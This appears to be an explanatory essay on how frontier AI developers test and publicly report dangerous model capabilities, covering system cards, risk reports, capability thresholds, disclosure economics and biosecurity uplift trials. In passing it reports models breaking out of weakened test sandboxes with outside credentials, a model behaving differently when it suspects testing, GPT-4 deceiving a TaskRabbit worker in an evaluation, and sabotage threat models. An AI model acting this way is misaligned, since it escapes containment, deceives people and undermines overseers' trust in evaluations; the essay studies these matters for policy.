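# Public reporting of dangerous AI model properties and what society can decide from it

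## What is public reporting of dangerous model properties?

Public reporting of dangerous model properties is the practice of testing AI models for abilities and behaviors that could contribute to serious harm, and publishing some of the results. It is done mainly by frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest level of general capability. These companies test whether a model can help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, break into computer systems or speed up AI research, and how it behaves without human direction. They publish the results in long documents, usually when they release a new model.

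Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, contains a good example of such reporting. Anthropic judged that the model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", a level it calls CB-1 (for chemical and biological). It also judged, while acknowledging some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public with the same biological safeguards (measures that limit harm, such as refusals, filters, access limits and security) as the previous Fable model.

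A reader with no training in biology can learn from those few lines that a model on public sale has the ability, behind its filters, to help someone make a known weapon. The developer doubts, though not with full confidence, that this ability extends to new weapons, and it has kept the existing protections in place. But the company that sells the model made this judgment itself, and the entry doesn't show how close the model came to CB-2.

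### Capabilities and tendencies

A dangerous property is a capability or behavioural tendency of a model that could contribute to serious harm. A capability is something the model can do when someone tries hard to get it to, while a tendency is something it does without being asked.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports measures of both a capability and a tendency from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. To measure the capability, Anthropic set the model to find 1,829 software flaws already published by others, and it found 89.6% of them. To measure the tendency, Anthropic put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or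 files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The newest model is the best of the family at finding software flaws and the least inclined to break out of the sandbox, so neither figure could have substituted for the other.

A capability test underestimates a model if testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training to bring out the model's full ability. A tendency test can make a model look better behaved than it is, because the model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic conceded that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, and the 3.1% figure deserves less weight for that reason.

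The distinction goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which separated "dangerous capability evaluations" from "alignment evaluations". Alignment evaluations test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities to cause harm. Developers still organise their documents this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one chapter on alignment, with sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, and a separate chapter on "preparedness", which covers capabilities.

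Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of truth or of the users' own interests. Models can do this without being asked, and users may enjoy it. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities and five behaviours that alignment tests should look for, and sycophancy is on neither list. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars or serious political upheaval. Any harm from sycophancy comes in small amounts to many people, so it fits awkwardly into documents about catastrophe.

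### From a worry to a published finding

A finding like the one about Fable 5.1 starts with a threat model, which is a plausible account of how harm would come about. In the threat model for known chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain a weapon they could not otherwise have made. The threat model determines what to test, since a lone amateur and a state laboratory would need different help. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the three most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

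The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do along the path that the threat model describes. It often measures uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams worked on problems that included one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger thezvi quotes the results from Anthropic's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans probably would not have worked.

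The developer then compares these results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said in advance that stronger safeguards or a new decision are needed. In December 2025, a model met OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gave a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, relative to the tools of 2021. A model would reach "Critical" if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole laboratory process without human intervention.

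These thresholds are set in words rather than numbers, so someone has to judge whether the test results amount to "meaningful". Microsoft defends this kind of wording by arguing that the science is young and the thresholds must apply to different models. xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, rely more on numerical benchmarks. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complained that the company had not made clear what higher score would have crossed the threshold. The complaint is fair, since a threshold that no result would cross does not constrain anyone, and it carries more weight coming from someone who accepts the verdict.

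Crossing a threshold should change a model's safeguards. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them even during development. Anthropic has responded by selling one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When Fable's filters block a request in one of those fields, an older Claude model answers it.

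The last step is publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes its main conclusions that both new models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The developer also decides which passages to remove, or redact, from the public version. For example, one line in the contents list of Anthropic's February report reads only "[Appendix redacted]".

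In practice, the steps repeat. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test weaker models before a big training run, test again at intervals during it, and keep testing after release, because users discover new techniques and companies keep changing their products. A report written for launch day can't include the results of testing after release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, now regularly tests models from ten developers on the same 542 biology prompts. According to its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most results stayed flat over a month, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November.

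### Four kinds of document

Rules, findings and accidents are published in different places. A safety framework sets out the rules that a developer adopts in advance: which threats it tracks, where the thresholds lie, and what it will do when a model crosses one. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks, of which nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release and eight give conditions for halting development. A framework contains no findings, but without one, a finding that a model has "CB-1 capabilities" would not commit the developer to any action.

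A model report, which companies call a system card or model card, covers one model or a closely related pair at the time of release. It can include unflattering results. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic disclosed that the model, when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious security requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison.

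A risk report appears periodically and covers all of a developer's models and safeguards together, including models that only its own staff use. An incident report describes an event that has already happened, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. Shevlane and colleagues used "incident report" more broadly, for any structured way of sharing worrying test results with other developers or regulators.

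Information in one of these documents can affect what appears in another. Anthropic became less sure of its models after what it called "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", and its risk report of August 2026 reflected this. The system card for Fable 5.1 then put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) at "low", up from "very low" in the previous assessment. Someone who read only the system card would see the new rating but have to look elsewhere for the events behind it.

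### Inside a risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first report under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had just rewritten. The report is about a hundred pages long, and Anthropic planned to publish a new one every three to six months. Each of its four main chapters covers one category of catastrophic risk. The summary rates these risks as follows.

| Category | What Anthropic fears | Rating, February 2026 |
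|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | A model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems, research or decisions | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Models speed up technical progress so much that power shifts abruptly or control slips | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups gain access to them | Very low but not negligible |
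| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create something far worse than past catastrophes | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Every chapter follows the same order: the threat model, the models that matter for it, their present capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, an overall assessment, future plans, and a comparison with what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. System cards mostly lack the discussion of safeguards. A model with a dangerous capability and excellent safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker model that anyone can steal, and only an assessment of both capabilities and safeguards will show this.

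In the sabotage chapter, Anthropic argued that neither its experience nor its training methods gave reason to expect a model with consistent dangerous goals, and that its tests had found no such goals. It also argued that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was not capable enough to have fooled those tests and could do little complicated reasoning out of sight. The company then examined each of eight routes to disaster, from planting hidden weaknesses in code to distorting decisions inside a government. An outsider can challenge any step in this argument, which is harder to do with a bare rating.

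Anthropic committed to answering two separate questions in the overall assessments. Marginal risk is the risk that its systems add beyond what other developers' systems already pose. Industry-wide risk, which Anthropic also calls "absolute" risk, is the level the world would face if every AI developer had similar models and practices. Suppose three companies sell models that would give a poisoner exactly the same help. If one model were taken off the market, the poisoner would switch to another, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of about zero. The three models together may still pose a large danger that nobody has reported. Marginal risk is useful to a company deciding about its own product, but a legislator deciding about the industry needs to know the industry-wide risk. A developer that publishes only its marginal risk leaves out the information that matters most to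 everybody else.

Anthropic concluded from its ratings that its work to date would "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The company assigned these ratings itself, in words rather than probabilities. It also chose the topics, and neither cyberattacks by users nor sycophancy has a chapter, though Anthropic notes that other risks matter to it too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so a reader who compares the two reports has to check whether a rating changed because the models changed or because the thresholds did.

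### How the practice grew

Model reports began with the model card, a short structured description that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2019. It had headings such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations", and its more modest aim was to tell engineers what somebody else's model was for. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten actual cards with 26 sets of ethical guidelines and found that developers wrote mostly about capability and reliability, and neglected matters such as fairness and the user's autonomy.

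OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023 that covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI and its outside testers had tested the model on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had tested whether the model could spread and sustain itself without human help. During that testing, the team used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the errand-running site TaskRabbit.

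*Model evaluation for extreme risks* followed later that year, with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. It built on these one-off exercises and proposed a scheme in which developers would use test results in decisions about training, release and security, and report the results to outsiders. The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and California and the European Union have since put some of these expectations into law.

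### Who reads the reports

Users are the obvious audience, and a model's tendency to make things up or tell them what they want to hear probably matters more to them than the weapons tests. Defenders, who protect computer networks or public health, want to know what is about to be used against them. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on open sale two weeks after it had limited comparable cyber abilities to vetted security teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* warned banks to assume that attackers now have the same tools as the banks' own defenders.

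Researchers read these reports to learn about testing methods. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, goes through the card's sixteen pages on biology and picks out tests that were new to him. In one of them, the model predicts the results of experiments that seven academics had run but not yet made public. Legislators or their staff read the reports to find out whether the industry needs rules.

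Rival developers are the most difficult audience for these reports. Shevlane and colleagues hoped that a company would avoid a training method if it learned that a rival had found it dangerous, but they also feared that a company would cut its safety work to catch up if it learned it was falling behind. As a compromise, they proposed that developers share alignment problems promptly but, before release, report only which dangerous capability thresholds a model has passed. Attackers can also read public reports. Some true information is an information hazard, meaning that publishing it could help someone cause harm, and just knowing that something is possible may be enough to help them.

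What should developers publish about each dangerous property, when hospitals, competitors and terrorists may all read the same report? What does anyone do differently because of what is published? How is the evidence affected when companies can choose whether to publish it?

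## How can a published report change what society does?

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows how dangerous it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A legislature that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Companies face the same problem. In 2025, several put extra safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

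Disclosure rules let a society gather evidence about AI while it decides whether to restrict it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a rule that makes developers test and report, because that rule would supply the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 measures of this kind, including registering models with a government and reporting incidents.

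Companies object that the paperwork is a burden and that each disclosure makes heavier rules more likely. Casper and colleagues answer that the big developers have already promised the most expensive items on the list, such as risk assessments, and that heavier rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how a democracy should work. This is a good answer, but it won't reassure a company that expects lawmakers to misread the evidence.

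People who disagree about how dangerous AI is have still agreed to look for evidence. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on advanced AI, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues compare such appeals to those that the tobacco and oil industries once used to delay regulation. But Newsom also asked three scholars for advice on what to do instead. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended that developers disclose more and that outsiders verify what they disclose.

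Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *Trust but Verify* for California's 2025 transparency law, which they expect to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. Two contributors have since gone to work for Anthropic and OpenAI, which is relevant because the approach lets companies design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for governments to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". All these sources describe what disclosure should achieve, but whether it does depends on what happens after publication.

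### From a finding to a decision

A finding prevents harm only through a series of five steps. The developer publishes it. Someone with the power to act reads it, understands it and changes a decision because of it. The developer then responds by fixing the model, tightening access or at least working within the new rules. If each step had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, only about a third of findings would complete all five.

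Reading and understanding take more than goodwill. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list four things that a government body needs before it can use safety information:

- enough security to protect it,
- the technical competence to draw conclusions from it,
- the staff and legal authority to respond,
- enough independence to respond impartially.

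They compare this combination to a muscle that governments have yet to grow. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, left out foundation models, the general-purpose models that today's chatbots run on. Information about these models hadn't reached the people writing the law in a form they could use, even though it wasn't secret.

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts and listed possible responses to news of a dangerous AI ability, many of which build defences. A government can study whether the computers that run the electricity grid need stronger protection, or ask companies that sell custom DNA to develop better ways to screen orders. Security firms can use the model itself to find flaws in critical systems and repair them before attackers exploit them.

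A developer can also respond by limiting who uses the model or withdrawing it, and a cloud company can refuse to host it. The developer can also pause work on a model until countermeasures exist. Legislators can pass new laws, but they want a specific danger to address. O'Brien and colleagues quote US congressman Ted Lieu, who said that being scared of frontier models was not enough for him and that he would need to know which danger a law was meant to prevent before legislating.

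Society can also accept the risk. This is reasonable when the danger is unlikely or the remedy would be worse than the harm, but people can only decide to accept a danger they know about.

Most of these responses take time. According to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders have that time only while attackers don't know about the ability or don't have access to a model that has it. Training a model of a given strength also gets cheaper every year. A report on today's strongest model is therefore an early warning about what many more people will be able to build later, which may be its most valuable use.

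A developer's response to a report matters as much as the government's. Kolt and colleagues expect companies to revise their practices after reading about a rival's safety failure, and careless companies to spend more on safety once outsiders can check their claims. Casper and colleagues add that courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. Both effects depend on someone comparing what different developers disclose.

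### An invented example with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 4% chance of making some serious harm possible. Society would lose 20 units if the harm happened. It could spend 1 unit on a defence that prevents the harm completely, but it would have to build the defence before anyone knows whether the danger is real.

Without further information, society compares the price of the defence, 1, with the expected loss from doing nothing, which is 4% of 20, or 0.8. The expected loss is smaller, so nobody builds the defence. This decision is sound, but in one case out of 25 it leads to a loss of 20.

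Now suppose the developer has a test that raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 40 are dangerous, and the test raises an alarm for 32 of them. It also raises an alarm for 96 of the 960 harmless ones. Only 32 of the 128 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises the chance of danger from 4% to 25%. The expected loss is then 25% of 20, or 5, so a defence that costs 1 is worthwhile. After a clean result, the chance of danger falls below 1%, and doing nothing remains the right choice.

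If the developer publishes every result, society pays for the defence in 12.8% of cases, at an average cost of 0.128. The test also misses a danger in 0.8% of cases, and each missed danger causes a loss of 20, which adds 0.16 on average. The total is 0.288, which is 0.512 less than it would be without the report.

| What happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No test, and society does nothing | 0.8 |
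| No test, and society builds the defence anyway | 1 |
| The developer publishes every result, and society builds the defence after an alarm | 0.288 |
| The developer publishes clean results and hides alarms, and readers ignore the silence | 0.8 |
| The developer publishes clean results and hides alarms, and readers treat silence as an alarm | 0.288 |

Three out of four alarms in this example are false, but society should still act on every one. A government that insisted on conclusive evidence would ignore them all, and its loss would stay at 0.8. The same reasoning answers the evidence dilemma, because evidence that can't settle whether a danger is real can still be good enough for people to judge when a modest precaution is worth taking.

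However, the report has no value if it can't change the decision. If the defence cost 6, nobody would build it even after an alarm, because the expected loss is only 5. If it cost 0.1, everybody would build it whatever the test found. The test result matters only when the defence costs between about 0.18 and 5. Nobody knows these figures precisely for real dangers, but it is still useful to ask what a reader of any published finding would do differently if the result had gone the other way.

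### Why silence ought to force disclosure

The last two rows of the table differ only in how readers treat silence. If readers treat it as bad news, a developer gains nothing by hiding an alarm. Economists developed this idea for ordinary sellers. If it held for AI developers, governments would not need to force them to publish anything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay quiet but may not lie. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers infer that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they infer that the box is empty. The seller expects these inferences, so he discloses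 the exact number. Paul Milgrom independently published the same result that year.

The process is called unravelling because the sellers stop being silent one after another, starting with the one who has the most apples. The seller with 100 apples labels his box. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so the seller with 99 labels his too, and so on down. Grossman found that, under his assumptions, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, even when the seller has a monopoly.

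Grossman's assumptions are demanding, and AI developers break most of them. If the assumptions held, a clean safety test would work like a full box. The developer with the cleanest results would publish them, the next cleanest would follow, and the public would soon assume the worst about any company that kept quiet.

Grossman's argument assumes, among other things, that buyers can check a seller's claim afterwards at no cost. He contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's judgment that its model falls below a threshold defined in words is closer to the doctor's claim.

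The argument also assumes that disclosure is free. Suppose that labelling a box costs as much as ten apples. A seller with 15 apples would keep only five apples' worth after paying for the label. If every number of apples is equally likely, sellers with fewer than about 20 leave their boxes unlabelled, and buyers pay roughly ten apples' worth for each. The seller with 15 does better by staying silent, because buyers no longer assume that a silent seller has nothing. They also can't tell a mediocre box from an empty one. Disclosure is a large burden for AI developers. Kolt and colleagues mention lost trade secrets, damage to reputation and legal liability, besides the work of collecting and writing up the results.

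The argument fails most seriously when readers don't know whether the developer has run the test at all, an exception that the economist Ronald Dye set out in 1985. In the invented example, if only one developer in five runs the test and those with clean results publish them, most of the silent developers never tested, which helps any developer that is hiding an alarm. Silence then raises the chance of danger from 4% to only about 4.7%. That is below the 5% at which the defence is worth building, so readers are right to ignore silence, and the expected cost is back at 0.8. If half of all developers test, silence implies a chance of about 6.4%. Society should then build the defence whenever a developer is silent, but it will do so in 56% of cases, usually when there is no danger, at a total expected cost of 0.644.

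A badly designed disclosure law could give developers more reason to avoid testing. If a company must publish whatever it finds, it can avoid bad news by not looking. Kolt and colleagues worry that a duty to disclose safety tests will deter some developers from testing rigorously. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer may obtain an engineer's email about a design flaw. A law that requires publication should therefore also require testing and specify how thorough it must be.

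Fines for concealment may not solve the problem either, because a larger penalty can lead to less disclosure, depending on who collects it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if he sells an asset while hiding an estimate of its value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught rises, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset sold without disclosure. A fine that goes to the state wouldn't raise the price this way, so the result doesn't carry over directly to AI law.

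Finally, readers must be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other players to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on their mistakes.

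A government reading a system card is in a very different position from volunteers playing a simple game, but the condition about feedback is still discouraging. A shopper who buys a bad box of apples finds out the same day, whereas nobody can learn from repeated experience how to interpret a developer's silence about biological weapons. In the invented example, the expected loss rises from 0.288 to 0.544 if society fails to act on half the alarms, whether the developer hid them or people overlooked them.

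Grossman's buyer wants more apples and pays less for an empty box, but AI customers may reward a dangerous ability. A company that buys a model to find flaws in its own software wants one that is very good at finding them. An attacker wants the same ability, and the harm would fall on people other than the buyer. The pressure on a silent developer therefore has to come from governments, insurers or the public.

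### What happened in other industries

The oil industry shows what can happen when the evidence stays inside the companies. Bommasani and colleagues recount that a 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. An engineer told the institute's secret task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

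Bommasani and colleagues conclude that independent risk assessment could have given policymakers the evidence they needed, but the history only partly supports this. They also note that the companies' findings matched academics' projections, so any government that wanted the basic finding could already get it. Disclosure would have added an admission by the party with the strongest motive to deny the problem, and would have made it harder to keep claiming that the science was uncertain. That would have helped a good deal in a political fight, but governments might still not have acted.

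The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, estimated that unchecked climate change could cost 5% of GDP a year, or up to 20% counting wider damage, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. As in the invented example, the precaution would cost much less than the loss, so expense was not an obvious obstacle. But the people who would have had to pay for it were not always those who stood to benefit.

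Seat belts show how slowly the later steps can go even when the danger is familiar. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959. The United States required belts in new cars in 1968, after years of fact-finding and opposition from carmakers, and in 1984, 65% of Americans polled still opposed mandatory seat belt laws. American road safety officials estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Nine years from invention to mandate may be tolerable for cars, but it may be too slow for AI models, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 within three months of each other.

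Each of these is a single case with no comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise, and Bommasani and colleagues picked them to illustrate lessons for AI. The cases can show where the steps from finding to decision fail, but readers can't use them to estimate how often disclosure works.

Sceptics doubt that published reports often change what society does. Policymakers like to compare AI disclosure to nutrition labels, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which covers disclosure about training data, uses the comparison to show how much a label cannot do by itself. Lawmakers hint at several protections, but the disclosures they require fall short of providing them. Producing a useful label and getting anyone to act on it take enforcement, money and people with the power to insist.

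A harsher criticism is that disclosure can replace action, which some scholars call "transparency washing". A company publishes a long document, a government takes credit for requiring it, and the product stays the same. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency doesn't repair harm by itself, and suggest that governments plan in advance how they will analyse what companies disclose and use it to make decisions.

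The usual reply to sceptics is that ordinary people don't have to read the documents, because experts read them on their behalf. Hardly anyone studies a company's accounts, but analysts and journalists do, and they tell everyone else when something is wrong. Bommasani and colleagues point out that citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to notice the harm a technology does, because governments have few staff to spare. Bloggers such as thezvi, researchers such as Turner and the trade press already read AI documents for the public in this way.

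This is a strong reply about reading and understanding a report, but it does less for the later steps. A blogger can explain that a threshold is vague but can't make the company make it more precise. Expert readers may also have interests of their own. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy had business affiliations in the field that the article didn't list. Even an honest intermediary can't read what the developer has withheld.

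### Telling the public or telling a few

The example so far assumes that everyone, including attackers, learns of an alarm at once. Two proposals from 2024 would avoid this by sending the most sensitive information to only a few recipients.

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information according to who needs it. Only governments would receive details of how a developer builds its models, such as the training data, the hardware and the plans for future training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts in universities and civil society would all receive test results, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join and prevent free-riding.

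To ease companies' fears about their reputations, other developers and outside experts could receive some reports with the company's name removed, though the tests described might reveal it. Companies could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. The proposed recipients don't include the general public. The scheme makes allowances for companies' secrets, and Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were based.

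O'Brien and colleagues propose a scheme based on a practice in computer security, where someone who discovers a software flaw tells those who can fix it before making it public. A "finder", who may be a developer or an independent researcher, reports a model's dangerous ability to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator judges how serious the ability is and passes the report to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. This is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability becomes public knowledge. In one of their hypothetical cases, testers find that a model is good at cyberattacks before its release, and the government and the developer use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

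Both proposals depend on a capable and willing recipient. O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency clearly owned some of the newer risks, such as deception by models. They also meant to build on a reporting duty that President Biden created by executive order in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A change of government can end a confidential reporting channel. Reports sent through one are also private, as the warning to the oil industry's task force was, so the public may never learn of them.

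Bommasani and colleagues favor publishing more. They argue that a developer can describe a risk in general terms without endangering anyone, especially if other models have already shown the same ability, but should share the details of a specific weakness first with those who can fix it. They also argue that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and can give real trade secrets to the government alone. Casper and colleagues similarly propose a redacted version of each document for the public and the full version for the authorities.

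Who should read a report about a danger depends on the decision to be made. A few people with precise instructions can repair a flaw in a power station's software, and publicity before they finish only helps attackers. But the whole society has to decide whether to pass a law, slow an industry down or live with a danger, and it can't do that from a briefing that only officials have read. Voters can decide without seeing the recipe for a weapon, as long as they know that the model can help someone follow one, how sure the developer is, and whether the government has received the full report.

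## What should developers publish about chemical and biological capabilities?

### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can ethically ask people to make a biological weapon to test whether a model helps them, so developers rely on substitutes, from written quizzes to supervised laboratory work on safer tasks.

Knowledge tests, which consist of questions with known answers about biology, chemistry or weapons, are the weakest evidence. If a model does badly even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably can't help an attacker much. A pass proves less, because much of this knowledge is already in textbooks, and a person with the right answer may still be unable to do the practical work.

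Troubleshooting tests come closer to actual laboratory work. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks how to fix problems with laboratory procedures, which draws on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn in the laboratory and rarely write down. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 57% on the test, the top of a range that began at 40%. But the test describes the problem accurately, while a beginner in a real laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

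In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model as an attacker might and judge how useful its answers are. Unlike a fixed quiz, this lets them ask follow-up questions and spot subtle errors that would ruin an attacker's effort. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes, records Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview gives specific, actionable information that saves even experts substantial time. However, experts know what to ask and which answers to ignore, so they may get more from the model than a novice would. There are also usually few of them; two specialists red-teamed Mythos Preview for chemical weapons.

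The strongest evidence comes from controlled uplift trials, which compare people working with the model to people working without it. Any difference beyond chance is the model's contribution. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic was the only one of the seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) that had reported such a trial.

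Anthropic later ran a virology trial with Mythos Preview. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. People helped by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those helped by the earlier Opus 4.6. This is a large effect, but the trial measured written work, and 4.3 critical errors is still a lot when a single one can make a plan fail.

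### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices do biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet, and registered their analysis in advance. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

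These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With only nine successes in total, chance could hide a large effect in either direction. A standard calculation from these counts gives a range from AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it.

The individual tasks are more informative, because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five, and the gap was widest in growing cells, where 68.8% of its members succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so AI may have made no difference.

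The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists over a summer. It can't rule out a modest benefit, and it is weak evidence about today's models, which are more than a year newer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) mentions a "1.42x uplift" from a study of 2025 models, probably this one, and isn't much worried by it. He is more concerned about AI that speeds people up tenfold or lets them do something they otherwise couldn't.

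People also disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge gives. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this protection and create a false sense of security. Its main case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One case can show that a determined person may get past the barrier, but not how often this happens, and making explosives is different from making viruses. Hong and colleagues' comparison group supports both sides, since five beginners completed the core sequence without AI and 71 did not.

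Readers need both quiz scores and trial results, along with the date of the trial and the models it used. Quiz scores alone leave readers to guess how the scores relate to real danger. A trial that found no significant difference may reassure readers too much if it is reported alone, especially if it was small.

### What a useful report contains

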